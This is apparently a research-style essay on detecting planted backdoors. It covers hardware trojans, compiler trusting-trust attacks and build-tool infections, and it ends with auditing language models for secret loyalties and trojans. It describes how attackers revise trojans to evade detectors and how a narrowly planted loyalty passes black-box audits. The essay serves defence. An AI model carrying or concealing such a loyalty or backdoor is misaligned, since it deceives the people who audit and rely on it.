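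UCI relies on tests alone to define correct behaviour, and no test suite covers everything a processor might do. An auditor with a complete specification could call any departure from it a fault, but Sturton and colleagues argue that without one, it isn't clear how to define malicious behaviour at all. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit meets its specification, avoids this problem but is impractical for a whole processor. The researchers suggest using it on small, security-critical modules and say it could have caught their own backdoor.

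### FANCI and the attackers who studied it

In 2013 Waksman and colleagues introduced FANCI, a tool that looks for suspicious logic without running any tests. It estimates how much each input influences a given output. This measure, called the control value, is the fraction of all input combinations in which flipping that input changes the output.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that should output 1 only when two ordinary inputs are both 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs and makes the circuit ignore one of the ordinary inputs when both triggers are 1. The four inputs have 16 possible combinations. Flipping a trigger input changes the output in only two of them, so each trigger input has a control value of 2/16, or 0.125. The ordinary inputs have values of 0.375 and 0.625.

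If the same trojan had 64 trigger inputs, each one would matter only when the other 63 were all 1, and its control value would fall below 3 × 10^-20. Making the trigger rarer therefore hides it from tests but makes it easier for FANCI to detect. FANCI also doesn't depend on the people who write the tests, so they can't skew its results.

Waksman and colleagues tested FANCI at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge. Research groups from several continents submitted designs, each with one backdoor meant to escape FANCI's detection. Because the groups could invent the whole design, the defenders often had no familiar version for comparison. The defenders had about three days in total and spent roughly an hour interpreting FANCI's results for each design.

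FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor but only a few of those that activated often. One team submitted a stealthy backdoor with a 66-bit trigger, and the gate that combined the 66 signals was easy to spot. The same team submitted two backdoors that FANCI missed. One activated on the chip's reset signal, and the other was active during part of every clock cycle.

Waksman and colleagues conclude that companies should use FANCI together with ordinary testing. A backdoor rare enough to escape the tests should have the low control values that FANCI looks for, while one active enough to escape FANCI should show up in the tests. The combination is sensible, but the contest evaluated only FANCI.

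The contest also exposed a weakness that didn't fit this division. The FANCI prototype mostly did not analyse past memory elements, and some designs had many of these between their gates. It still caught the stealthy backdoors, but some took a long time to track down.

Zhang and colleagues exploited this in 2014 with DeTrust, a method for redesigning a trojan's trigger. DeTrust spreads the trigger over several stages and mixes it with the chip's normal logic, so that no single stage contains an input with a suspiciously low control value, even though the complete trigger can still be extremely rare. It also defeats VeriTrust, a detector that looks for inputs with no apparent role in the chip's normal function. Zhang and colleagues propose extensions to both detectors that would make such attacks harder, but these need much more computation and don't solve the problem.

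They also point out that FANCI's independence from tests can help an attacker, who doesn't have to guess which tests the defenders will run. The attacker can run FANCI on the trojan in private and revise the design until FANCI no longer flags it. The defenders can set a stricter threshold, but if the trojan resembles normal logic, a threshold that catches it will also flag a lot of normal logic that someone has to examine.

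### Whether benchmark trojans resemble real ones

Before DeTrust, FANCI and VeriTrust had detected every trojan in Trust-Hub, a public collection that researchers use to compare detectors. Those results gave little indication of how the tools would perform against an attacker who had studied them. Zhang and colleagues report that even simple code coverage catches many of the Trust-Hub trojans, although Hicks and colleagues had already shown how to evade code coverage. Many trojans in the collection are evidently easier to find than those an informed attacker would build.

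The 2013 contest was more realistic because the attackers knew which tool they had to beat. But it mainly involved small designs, and the rules excluded trojans that relied on physical effects such as heat. The attackers were also researchers competing for points, with far less time and money than a state could provide.

Detectors based on machine learning face the same problem if they are trained on collections of known trojans. A good score may mean only that the detector recognises the habits of the people who built the collection. Attackers can use machine learning too. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites ATTRITION, a 2022 project that used reinforcement learning to attack trojan detection methods. A useful benchmark would therefore include trojans already revised to evade the detector being tested.

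### Measuring power against a golden reference

A trojan added at the foundry doesn't appear in the design files, so UCI and FANCI can't find it, and an auditor needs to examine the chip itself. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal and colleagues proposed measuring side effects of the chip's operation, such as power consumption, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. A trojan's circuitry uses some power even if it never changes an output during the test.

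The method needs a golden reference, a chip or design known to be clean. The auditor measures a few chips from a batch, then takes them apart to confirm that they are genuine. The measurements of these chips form a fingerprint for the whole family. The auditor then uses statistical tests to compare the other chips with this fingerprint, without destroying them. Manufacturing always produces slight differences between chips, so the tests must distinguish a trojan from normal variation.

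In simulations of power use, Agrawal and colleagues could detect trojans between 1,000 and 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. On a chip with 100 million transistors, a trojan of that relative size would have 10,000 to 100,000 transistors, whereas the logic that recognises a 64-bit trigger needs only a few hundred. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that to find smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors, companies would have to change how they design chips.

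The fingerprint can also fail if every chip in the batch contains the same trojan. If the auditor misses the trojan when taking the specimens apart, it becomes part of the fingerprint and every chip will pass.

### Comparing the chip with its layout

Puschner and colleagues tested how well an auditor can carry out that closer examination on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller features let a manufacturer fit more circuitry into the same area but are harder to see clearly.

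A red team made ten changes to the design files for each chip, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing what to look for or where. The red team altered the files rather than the chips because a third party had already manufactured the chips, as All About Circuits explains. The files and chips then did not match, as would happen if a foundry had tampered with the chips.

The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that contain a chip's gates. A layout also has filler cells, which take up unused space and do no computing. Some changes amounted to adding a logic cell where the files showed filler, and others to replacing one type of logic cell with another. The red team chose the positions at random and changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells.

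The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then photographed it with an electron microscope. Software joined the pictures and matched each cell to its position in the design files. To find added cells, the software checked for electrical connections in places that should have contained only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared every cell with a reference image of the type named in the files.

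| Feature size | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours | about 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours | about 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours | about 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours | about 4 hours |

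The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells, which were easier to find because a logic cell looks quite different from filler. The three changes it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where different cell types were hardest to tell apart. (Another slide in the researchers' talk gives six added and four replaced cells per chip, but their results use the split shown here.)

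The 90-nanometre chip, the oldest generation, produced more false alarms than the next two combined, so false alarms did not rise steadily as features shrank. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, so careful sample preparation matters as well as feature size. Even the worst result was manageable, since the software left a person only 367 of the almost 1.5 million cells on the 28-nanometre chip to check.

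Puschner and colleagues think better microscopes or algorithms could improve the results. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a member of the team says machine learning could probably find the changes the team missed on the smallest chips. This seems more promising than training a detector on known trojans, because the software would mainly need to learn what each type of normal cell looks like, and every chip provides hundreds of thousands of examples.

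The exercise was easier for the blue team than a real attack in one way, because the red team chose positions at random, whereas an attacker who knew about the inspection would choose replacements that looked as similar as possible to the originals. But each change affected only one cell, while a working trojan might need many, which would give the blue team more chances to notice one. The exercise also didn't cover trojans made only by rerouting the wires in higher layers.

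Imaging destroys the chip, so the result applies directly only to the specimen examined. A malicious foundry could put the trojan in only some chips. An auditor could combine the two physical methods by imaging a few specimens and then using their power fingerprints to check the rest. But the chips that customers use would then have been checked only by fingerprinting, the weaker method, which would limit what the auditor could say about them.

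### Changes that leave the shapes alone

Comparing shapes under a microscope reveals a malicious change only if it alters a visible shape. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) described a trojan that leaves the visible shapes unchanged. Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how each transistor conducts electricity. An attacker at the foundry could change the doping of some transistors so that part of the circuit stopped working properly, without adding a transistor or moving a wire.

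The researchers applied the idea to a random-number generator used for encryption. The altered generator produced numbers that an attacker could guess much more easily, but it still passed its built-in tests. Juniper's altered constant Q also weakened a generator without any obvious sign.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that these changes were visible. When they removed a chip's upper layers, areas with different doping appeared lighter or darker under an electron microscope. The designers of the earlier trojan had hidden it only from the kinds of inspection they had considered. But finding it requires an auditor to photograph an additional layer, which makes the inspection more expensive.

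This contest went differently from the one over UCI and FANCI. The attackers found something the inspectors weren't measuring, and the inspectors recovered by measuring it. They didn't need a new theory of what malicious circuitry looks like, because the design still specified the correct doping for every transistor. The contest may not be over, since *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* examines how attackers could corrupt standard cell libraries, the catalogues designers choose cells from. If a corrupted cell looked the same as a clean one, comparing cell shapes would not reveal it.

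### Trojans outside the laboratory

Researchers built nearly all the trojans they studied. Some exist in silicon. Zhang and colleagues mention a working wireless encryption chip built to demonstrate a trojan that leaked the chip's secret keys. But hardly any hardware trojans have been confirmed in products that someone sold or used.

The best-known candidate is a hidden way into a military-grade chip, which Skorobogatov and Woods reported in 2012. The chip was an FPGA, a type that customers configure after buying it. Someone who knew the hidden key could read out the chip's configuration and access or change sensitive information. The manufacturer replied that the key was for analysing failed chips. Zhang and colleagues say that this still fits the dictionary definition of a backdoor, since the access was undocumented. Both sides agree that the key existed but disagree about why, and inspecting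 the chip could not settle that disagreement.

The small number of confirmed cases should make us somewhat less worried that trojans are common. Attackers may have little reason to corrupt a chip when software offers an easier route, as it did in the xz attack. But the small number is weak evidence, because few people can check a chip for trojans. Examining each chip in Puschner's study took between 26 and 58 hours of imaging and analysis, required an electron microscope and the chip's design files, and destroyed the chip. A company that buys finished chips usually doesn't have those files. Hicks and colleagues add that accidental bugs are so common that malice is hard to prove even when someone finds a fault.

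### What the trusted layout contributed

Researchers defeated both UCI and FANCI about a year after each was published. Both tools searched for a general feature of trojans. UCI flagged circuitry that does nothing during tests, and FANCI flagged inputs that rarely affect the output. Attackers who knew which feature a tool searched for could build a trojan that lacked it.

Puschner's blue team compared the chip with its layout, which specified what should be at each position. Any difference was therefore worth investigating, whatever it did and however rare its trigger was. To escape detection, even an attacker who knew exactly how the inspection worked would have had to make a physical change too subtle for the microscope. The comparison that exposed the 2003 attempt to backdoor Linux could likewise reveal a change regardless of what it did.

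The advantage depends on the layout being free of trojans. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the attacker worked at the factory or intercepted the chips in transit, and that nobody had tampered with any earlier step. If an insider had put the trojan in the design, the microscope images would have matched the layout perfectly. Inspecting a finished chip therefore works best when somebody else has already protected the design, and an AI model's weights have no comparable layout to protect.

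## Checking the tools that build software: the trusting-trust attack and its remedies

Reviewers can read the source code of ordinary software, unlike an AI model's weights. But before a computer can run the software, a program called a compiler must translate the source into a binary, a file of processor instructions that people find very hard to read. An auditor can learn what the binary does from the source only if the compiler translated it faithfully. The compiler is also a binary, produced by an earlier compiler.

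### From Multics to Thompson's lecture

In 1974 the US Air Force published a report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell on the security of Multics, an operating system that influenced Unix. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall that they also planted a backdoor in the developers' copy of Multics at MIT to see whether anyone would notice. Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped the backdoor to the Pentagon. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Although the report hinted at the backdoor, it stayed hidden until about a year after the report came out, when it caused an unexpected error during a security audit at General Motors, which also used Multics.

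The backdoors the report described were changes to binaries, so customers could remove them by recompiling Multics from source. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source for this purpose. But the report also explained how an attacker could defeat this precaution by putting a backdoor in the compiler, which could then add backdoors to the operating system. Honeywell's compiler for the PL/I language was itself written in PL/I, so the backdoor could also reinsert itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler.

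Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about this idea and built it. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), first shows with a harmless example how a compiler's binary can contain information that its source lacks. C programmers write a vertical tab as \v, which the computer stores as the number 11. To add \v to a C compiler, Thompson puts the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. He can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The source now defines \v as \v, and the number 11 remains only in the binary, which copies it into every later version.

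The attack works in the same way. A simplified version has three steps:

1. An attacker adds two rules to a compiler's source. The first adds a master password whenever the compiler processes the login program. The second adds both rules whenever the compiler processes its own source. The attacker compiles this altered source with a clean compiler, which produces a corrupted compiler.
2. The attacker installs the corrupted compiler as the official one and deletes both rules from the source.
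3. An auditor reads the source of the compiler and the login program and finds nothing wrong, because both are now clean. To be safe, the auditor recompiles them. The installed compiler adds the rules to the new compiler and the master password to the new login program.

The auditor can repeat the third step any number of times with the same result. Comparing the new compiler with the old one doesn't help, because the two will be identical. Many compiler projects use a similar comparison, called the bootstrap test, to look for accidental errors, but Wheeler (2009) notes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a corrupted compiler can pass it.

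According to Wheeler, Thompson also corrupted the disassembler, a tool that displays a binary's instructions in readable form, so that it hid the malicious code from anyone examining the binary. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He said he could have attacked an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead, and that such attacks are harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

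Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's demonstration. Wheeler writes that Thompson successfully attacked another group at Bell Labs, that nobody detected the attack, and that the compiler never left the company. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, says that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally ended the attack by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code. The notes are second-hand, so their account deserves less weight. If this account is accurate, a bug exposed Thompson's backdoor, much as slow logins exposed the one in xz.

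Nobody knows how long such a backdoor would survive in a compiler that people were actively developing. The second rule has to identify the compiler's source, so a large enough rewrite could stop the backdoor from spreading without revealing it. Wheeler replies that an attacker could include several rules that match different parts of the source, so some would probably still work after any one change.

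### Infected tools outside the laboratory

Attackers have infected real development tools, but by simpler means than Thompson's. *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016), a blog post about the lecture, mentions a virus that infected the Delphi programming system in 2009. The virus, Induc, altered a standard library that Delphi includes in the programs it builds. When those programs ran on other developers' computers, they infected the copies of Delphi there. Thompson's backdoor passed from one compiler to the next when someone recompiled the compiler.

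XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015, spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps. Developers downloaded these copies from unofficial sites, and the copies added malicious code to the apps built with them. The altered copies didn't infect later versions of Xcode, so developers could fix the problem by installing a clean copy from Apple and rebuilding their apps.

The SolarWinds attackers corrupted the build system. According to *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a malicious program waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file during the build. The compiler itself was not compromised, but it compiled the altered file, so the product contained a backdoor that wasn't in the company's source repository. Rebuilding the product from the repository on an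 uninfected machine would have produced a different binary.

Malka and colleagues describe Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads by stealing a software maintainer's credentials and publishing infected versions of the maintainer's other packages. But each infected package contains malicious source code that a reviewer can find, and rebuilding the package from clean source removes the infection. Thompson's attack is harder to remove because the developers' source is already clean.

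### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested a remedy in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and tested it. The auditor uses a second, unrelated compiler to build a reference, then compares the suspect compiler with that reference.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) presents the simplest case, in which a compiler's developers compiled it with itself. Here, A is the suspect binary, s_A is its published source, and T is the second compiler. The notation c(s, X) means the binary produced by compiling source s with compiler X.

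| Step | Compiler used | Source compiled | Output | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | s_A | c(s_A, A) | Identical to A |
| First compilation | T | s_A | c(s_A, T) | Works like A but need not be identical to it |
| Second compilation | c(s_A, T) | s_A | c(s_A, c(s_A, T)) | Identical to A |

The preliminary check makes sure that the auditor has the right source, settings and supporting files. It can't detect Thompson's attack, since a corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself exactly.

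The first compilation normally produces a binary that differs from A, because T chooses different processor instructions. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers each translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The binaries will almost certainly differ, but both will print 4.

In the same way, c(s_A, T) and an honest A are two translations of one program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Because this program is a compiler, its output is also a binary. When the auditor uses c(s_A, T) to compile s_A, the result should be exactly what an honest A would produce from s_A, which is A itself. If A contains hidden rules that are not in s_A, the output of this second compilation won't contain them, so it won't match A.

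Developers often build a new version of a compiler with an older one. In that case the auditor compiles the older version's source, s_P, with T, uses the result to compile s_A, and compares the output, c(s_A, c(s_P, T)), with A.

Earlier writers had proposed using a different compiler to remove a backdoor, but they hadn't noticed that the final result could be identical to the original. This matters because a computer can easily check whether two files are identical, while no general procedure can decide whether two different programs always behave the same. Double-compiling also lets the auditor build the reference from source, whereas checking chips with power measurements requires first finding a clean chip.

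Wheeler proved two results in formal logic. First, if the final output matches A and the method's assumptions hold, A corresponds to its source. Second, if A came from that source under normal conditions, the final output will always match A. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption was false, though not necessarily that someone tampered with A.

### What the second compiler has to get right

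The method assumes that compilation is deterministic, meaning that a compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Timestamps, random numbers and the order in which parallel tasks finish can all change the output. Engineers can usually remove these sources of variation from a compiler, but making a repeated training run produce identical weights is much harder.

The auditor also needs the correct source code for A and, if necessary, for the version that built it. T must interpret the language as that source code requires, including any non-standard features. The comparison program and the computers running the test must be free of tampering that could change the result.

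T doesn't have to be completely clean, because the test uses it only to compile s_A (or s_P). Suppose T contains a backdoor that adds a master password to login programs. The test never uses T to compile a login program, so the backdoor has no effect on the result. If T did corrupt its compilation of s_A, a corrupted A would pass only if T caused the same corruption that A contains. Any other corruption would produce a mismatch, so the auditor would get a false alarm or find a real attack, but wouldn't wrongly clear A.

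T can also be slow, expensive or poor at optimising programs. A simple compiler with few features is easier to verify than a commercial one, and might suit this job even if nobody would want it for everyday work. Wheeler suggests that an auditor could use a private compiler that nobody outside the audit has seen, since an attacker would find it very hard to prepare for one.

Using T only as a separate check is safer than building every new version of A with it. Otherwise T would become the best target, because an attacker who corrupted it could infect all future versions of A. When T is only a check, the attacker has to corrupt both A and T. The auditor can make this harder by repeating the test with other compilers. If the chance that the attacker had corrupted any given compiler were 1 in 20, the chance that they had corrupted all of three independent compilers would be 1 in 8,000. The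 true chance could be much higher, because a state that could corrupt one compiler company might well be able to corrupt three.

Separately written programs may not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Wheeler argues that this matters little for double-compiling, because two programmers may well misunderstand the same difficult part of a specification but are extremely unlikely to create the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. His argument is convincing for accidental errors, so the main doubt is whether an attacker could have tampered with both compilers.

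### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler. He used GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux distributions, as the second compiler. The results didn't match at first, and it took him a lot of work to find the two innocent causes.

The first problem was a bug in how tcc handled some small numbers. A copy of tcc built with GCC used a short form of certain instructions, while a copy built with tcc used a longer form that had the same effect. The second was that tcc stored some ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte spaces without setting the two spare bytes, so their contents depended on the computer's environment. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, the compiler and its supporting library matched exactly.

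This trial showed that the method could work on a real compiler, but it provided limited evidence that tcc was clean. Wheeler had also used GCC to start the chain of builds that produced the tcc under test. If GCC had contained an attack on tcc, both sides of the comparison could have inherited it.

The next trial included a compiler with a known backdoor. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one malicious. Both correctly compiled a factorial program, and each could reproduce itself from the correct compiler's source. They gave different results only when compiling a login program.

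Double-compiling produced an exact match for the correct compiler and a mismatch for the malicious one. Listing the differences revealed code that looked for the login program, which a correct compiler has no reason to do. Wheeler knew in advance which compiler was malicious, but the comparison didn't depend on that knowledge. A large compiler would have been a harder test, because harmless differences could have obscured the malicious ones.

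Wheeler's third trial showed that the method could handle a large compiler. He had hoped to check a copy of GCC that came with Fedora, but after many attempts he found that the project hadn't recorded enough information to recreate that copy exactly. He therefore built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and checked it, using Intel's C compiler as T.

He chose this older version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile three newer versions he tried. Intel was a separate organisation, and its compiler was unlikely to share much code with GCC, since copying that code would have broken GCC's licence. An attacker would therefore have needed access to both organisations and different malicious code for each.

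The trial succeeded, but Wheeler did not test a copy of GCC that the public was using. He also did not check several supporting tools, including the assembler, which turns GCC's output into processor instructions, and the linker, which combines the pieces of a program. He said the method could cover these tools if the auditor treated them as parts of the compiler, although this would take more work.

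Two of the three trials ran into ordinary obstacles before they could provide evidence about tampering. If mismatches are common and take weeks to explain, auditors may start to dismiss them, and an attacker can hide a malicious difference among the innocent ones, as happened with the xz release archive. Making compilation reproducible before an audit therefore improves security and saves time.

### What a match proves

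A match proves, under the method's assumptions, that the binary corresponds to the source, but not that the source is harmless. If s_A contains visible code that adds a master password to login programs, a correct build of A will add that password, and double-compiling will still produce an exact match.

The source code of earlier versions matters too. Suppose an attacker puts the two rules in s_P, uses the result to build A, and removes them from s_A. If the auditor starts the test from s_P, T will compile the rules into a corrupted compiler, which will then reproduce the corrupted A exactly when it compiles s_A. Wheeler therefore says someone must review both s_P and s_A. When the two are similar, the reviewer can read one in full and then only the differences.

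The method can't establish that the compiler is free of bugs either. Wheeler points out that tcc's faulty number handling did not rule out a match, because the binary could correspond to the source even though the source did not follow the rules of the C language.

The result is still valuable because it reduces the problem to reviewing source code. That review can be difficult, since a malicious change can be as small as Jia Tan's stray full stop. But source is much easier to review than a large binary, and after a successful test the auditor knows that the review applies to the compiler people run. Outside reviewers can repeat the test after the compiler's release, and the developer doesn't have to change how it builds or distributes the compiler.

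### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds make exact comparison possible for software other than compilers. The same source and tools always give the same output, so an independent person can rebuild a program and compare it with the published version.

Independent rebuilds would make the SolarWinds method much harder to use. The attacker could still change the source on the company's build machine, but a rebuild elsewhere would produce a different result. To hide the change, the attacker would have to corrupt every machine that people used for checking. For a closed-source product, at least one independent rebuilder would need access to the source.

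Exact comparison requires controlling details that don't affect how a program works. One of tcc's libraries, for example, used a file format that recorded when each part was compiled. Wheeler avoided this by comparing the files from an earlier stage of the build, before the timestamps were added. Missing records were a bigger obstacle for Fedora's copy of GCC, because nobody could rebuild it exactly without knowing what had gone into it.

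Some Linux distributions now routinely record this information. NixOS, for example, uses a package manager called Nix. Each package has a recipe that precisely defines its build environment, and Nix keeps undeclared files and tools out of the build. This makes it much easier for someone else to repeat a build than it was for Wheeler to recreate Fedora's compiler.

Reproducibility alone doesn't stop Thompson's attack, because independent rebuilders who use the same corrupted compiler will reproduce the same backdoor, even if they are honest and work on separate machines. They need to use different compilers or find a trustworthy way to build the first compiler.

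### Starting from a seed small enough to read

Building a compiler requires a compiler, so every distribution starts from an initial set of binaries, called the bootstrap seed. Developers use the seed to build basic tools from source, then use those tools to build better ones, until they have everything the distribution needs.

The NixOS seed contains about twenty precompiled programs, including a C compiler and a C library. Auditing all of these binaries would take a lot of work. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to reduce the number of unreadable binaries that people have to trust.

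GNU Guix, another distribution, has taken this furthest among the examples Malka and colleagues discuss. Its bootstrap starts from a binary of a few hundred bytes, which a specialist could check instruction by instruction, and builds the remaining tools from source. The Camlboot project does something similar for the compiler of the OCaml programming language and uses diverse compilation to check the result.

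A small seed removes the large binaries in which an attacker could hide Thompson's rules, but it leaves a long series of intermediate tools whose source someone has to read. The builds also run on a processor and an operating system, and either could interfere with them if it were corrupted, so Thompson's warning about microcode still applies.

Guix shows that a distribution can work this way in practice, but others still start from much larger seeds. Bootstrapping provides a trustworthy starting point if the seed and source are clean, and reproducible builds then let others check that a published program came from that process.

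### An attack that doesn't need a compiler

In 2026 Malka and colleagues demonstrated a trusting-trust attack that used an ordinary utility called strip. After a compiler produces a program, strip removes information that the program doesn't need to run. It rewrites a large share of the finished programs in a distribution, though it doesn't read or produce source code.

The researchers replaced the copy of strip in the NixOS seed with a corrupted one and left the source code and build recipes unchanged. The corruption passed to each new copy of strip that the bootstrap built, including the one developers use to build packages for the finished distribution. The final tools no longer referred to the original seed, so an auditor who checked only their current dependencies wouldn't have found the source of the infection.

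Malka and colleagues then built the graphical installer for NixOS, which contains 1,199 package outputs. Every package built, and all of NixOS's functional tests for the installer passed. They ran 3,791 programs from the command line and found that 3,790 were infected. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns strip off.

The infected programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust, Go and Lua. A corrupted C compiler would directly affect only the programs it compiled, but strip handles finished programs regardless of language. An auditor who ranked tools by complexity would probably have started with the compiler, even though strip could affect a wider range of programs.

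The demonstration covered one version of NixOS on one type of processor. Other distributions have different bootstraps and may not run strip by default. The researchers also designed their prototype to be easy to detect, with each infected program displaying a message when it started, but a real attacker could make the infection less conspicuous by limiting it to new copies of strip and a single target.

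Malka and colleagues say that double-compiling and reproducible builds would both miss the attack. Double-compiling changes the compiler, but a corrupted copy of strip used on both sides of the comparison can corrupt both results in the same way. A reproducible build that starts from the same seed will contain the same infection. Signed records of each build step don't help, because they would accurately show that the expected tools ran in the expected order.

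This is more a limit on how people apply double-compiling than a flaw in its logic. Wheeler already assumed that no other program in the test had been tampered with in a way that affects the result, and he had warned that an attacker could use an assembler, a library or the operating system. An auditor could extend the test by treating strip as part of the compiler and replacing it with an unrelated tool for the first round, but it is hard to know which tools to include.

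### Choosing which tools to check

Malka and colleagues give three conditions for a tool that can sustain such an attack. People must rely on a ready-made copy before they build the tool from source. The old copy must have an opportunity to modify the new one during the build. The new copy must then do the same job in later builds.

They applied these conditions to nearly forty utilities that the NixOS build process calls directly. Besides strip, only patchelf, which adjusts where finished programs look for their libraries, clearly met all three. The copying tools install and cp might also qualify, depending on how a package installs its files. Programs such as make, sed and tar didn't qualify, because their usual work doesn't involve rewriting finished programs.

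The list gives auditors a reasonable order of work, but the search didn't cover tools that individual packages call through their own build instructions. The conditions identify tools that can keep an infection going, and a tool that doesn't meet them can still do harm. An attacker who corrupted a program that edits source files during a build could use it to put a backdoor in a product without infecting the program's successor, much as the SolarWinds attackers did. Auditors therefore still need to check other tools that can change the product.

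A full-source bootstrap makes the first condition harder to meet. If the seed doesn't include a prebuilt copy of strip, the developers have to build their first copy from source, so an attacker has no strip binary in the seed to replace. For a distribution with a larger seed, the auditor can repeat the bootstrap from an unrelated seed and compare the final tools. Corrupted tools would match only if both seeds contained the same attack.

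At an AI company, the list of tools would include the programs that convert or compress a model's weights after training. These programs are easy to overlook because they do no training, but a single corrupted copy could alter every model the company releases. They don't usually process their own replacements, so reinstalling a clean copy should stop the corruption from spreading to new models. An AI agent that can modify its own code, however, could meet all three conditions.

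## Auditing a finished AI model for a planted loyalty

An auditor who receives only a finished model can't check who trained it or which tools they used, so the audit has to rely on the model itself. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also examines the model's weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output).

The auditor can question the model, run it through automated scenarios or search for a trigger. All three are easier with a clean model for comparison.

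### Comparing the model with an earlier version

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A trusted checkpoint is the closest thing an auditor has to a golden reference, because any planted behaviour in the finished model that the checkpoint lacks must have come from later training.

The simplest comparison gives both versions the same inputs. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight language models, to be loyal to a particular politician. They then compared the loyal models with the originals on ordinary conversations using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next word. The three main loyal models all scored below 0.005, so an auditor comparing everyday answers would have seen almost no difference. To detect the loyalty,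 the comparison would have had to include conversations that activated it.

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can help reveal what it was trained on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent using this comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than methods that relied on prompting.

But that model had been through narrow training on one subject. A commercial model's post-training changes it in many intended ways, and a planted change could go unnoticed among them, as one altered build file did in the xz release archive. Even narrow training has side effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their own test models with the original, they found invented facts, off-topic tangents and occasional inappropriate content that nobody had planted. An auditor would have to investigate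 all of these.

A checkpoint is also useless as a reference if it already contains the loyalty. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Three of the four kinds of planted behaviour measurably survived post-training. Comparing the base model with the finished one would not have exposed those three, because both models had them. Comparing a chip with its design fails in the same way if the design was already corrupted when an honest foundry made the chip.

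### Searching for a trigger

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested detectors that do not need a clean copy of the suspect model. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, the programme's word for backdoors. Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which the evaluators ran offline on hidden test models. This prevented anyone from studying a difficult model by hand.

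The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, usually with a detector trained on models known to be clean or trojaned. It is fast, but it becomes less accurate as models grow, because the traces of a trojan no longer stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that would cause it. For example, software can gradually adjust a small patch of pixels until adding it to any picture makes an image classifier label that picture "bullfrog". If "bullfrog" needs a much smaller patch than other labels, the patch may be a planted trigger.

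Inversion is harder for language models, because software can't gradually turn one word into another. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. However, they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's massive language models. The programme's largest models had 9 billion parameters.

A patch that fools a model doesn't prove tampering, since researchers can find such patches for clean models too. False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. Looking at the recovered trigger may not reveal whether someone tampered with the model either. In one competition, a TrojAI team used an image generator to make recovered triggers easier to recognise, and 100 people tried to identify each one from a list of eight options. While 92% recognised a clownfish, only 5% recognised wood grain, which is worse than guessing.

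The programme's detectors could also perform poorly on unreliable trojans. In a 2024 round on language models, the evaluators included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams separated the clean and trojaned models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose trojans all fell below that threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable trojans made little difference. The weakness still matters for secret loyalties, because a principal who wants many small favours from a widely used model doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

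In February 2026 Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for open-weight language models that relies on memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When Microsoft's researchers prompted backdoored models with the formatting markers that normally structure a conversation, the models produced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

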